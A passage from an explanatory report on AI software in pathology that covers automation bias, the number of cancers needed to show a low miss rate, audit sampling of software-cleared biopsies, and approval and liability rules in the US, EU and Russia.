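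A doctor's check can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In at least 15 of the French readings in which a pathologist using the AI missed a cancer, the AI had identified it but the pathologist chose "severely abnormal" instead. The software saves doctors little time if they have to reread every slide as carefully as before, but if they read less carefully because it is usually right, their check will do little to catch its errors.

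The argument for autonomy depends on evidence that few tools have. A tool that finds all of 109 cancers could still have a true miss rate of nearly 3%. As a rough rule, a tool has to find 3 ÷ r cancers in a row to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below r. That means about 300 cancers for a rate below 1% and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Those cases would have to come from the laboratory's own patients and scanners.

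Checking a random sample of the cases the software clears takes less work, but it detects problems slowly. Suppose a laboratory lets software clear 10,000 biopsies a year, and the software misses a disease in ten of them. Rereading 5% of the cleared biopsies would find one of these errors every two years on average. Adding slides with known diseases to the queue would test the software more efficiently, if they included rare and awkward cases.

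The dispute over autonomy hardly arises for a model like Hemotest's, because its agreement with the pathologist was low and nobody could test it thoroughly on every disease in every organ. Autonomy is a more serious option for a narrow task such as clearing ordinary stomach biopsies, where a laboratory can count the misses. But the pathology studies described above tested software beside doctors or on stored slides, and none followed patients whose biopsies no doctor had read.

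Official statements in Russia have been more optimistic than Leman's. On 4 December 2026, Vedomosti's *Мурашко: качество медицинской диагностики с ИИ выросло более чем на 20%* reported health minister Mikhail Murashko's claim that AI raises the quality of medical diagnosis by 20% or more. The headline and summary give no study, disease or measure of quality for the figure, so 20% could mean many things. The French result, for example, can be described as a rise of six percentage points in the share of cancers detected or as a 35% fall in the number missed. Murashko was speaking about medical diagnosis in general, so the figure may come largely from fields other than pathology.

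### What the law permits and who is responsible

Regulators approve a particular product for a particular use, so permission for one pathology tool does not extend to AI in general. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate's cancer detector as a second reader, which a pathologist uses to confirm a diagnosis. The last stage of ARTICULATE PRO went beyond that role, because pathologists could see the tool's answer from the start. Browning and colleagues report that the tool also has the UKCA and CE-IVD marks, which allow its sale in Britain and Europe, and that these cover the image formats of the scanners in the study. A laboratory with a different scanner would have to check whether the approval covers it.

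The FDA has accepted autonomous diagnosis elsewhere in medicine. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist interpreting the image. Its task is narrow and the next step is simple, since patients with a positive result are referred to an eye doctor.

In the European Union, the 2017 regulation on in vitro diagnostics puts software for diagnosing cancer from tissue in its second-highest risk class, which requires an assessment by an outside body. The AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that their overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The Act does not require a person to check every result, and its duties for medical devices were not due to apply before August 2027.

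Russia's main health law, No. 323-FZ, treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device and generally requires state registration before doctors can use a device. The law assigns diagnosis to the attending doctor. Leman's position is therefore close to existing law.

Approval does not settle who is responsible when a diagnosis is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues cite unresolved liability as one reason hospitals use AI to support doctors instead of replacing them. A pathologist who signs a report is professionally responsible for it, and patients usually claim against the hospital or laboratory. Russian law requires medical organisations to compensate patients for harm caused by staff.

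The manufacturer may be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving either could be difficult if the tool misses 1% of cancers, as the manufacturer warned in its documentation, and a doctor was supposed to catch them.

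*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) says that hospitals can reduce automation bias but not reliably remove it, and that it becomes more likely when doctors are busy or trust the system. The paper proposes a no-fault scheme, under which an injured patient could receive compensation without first proving whether the doctor or the software was to blame.
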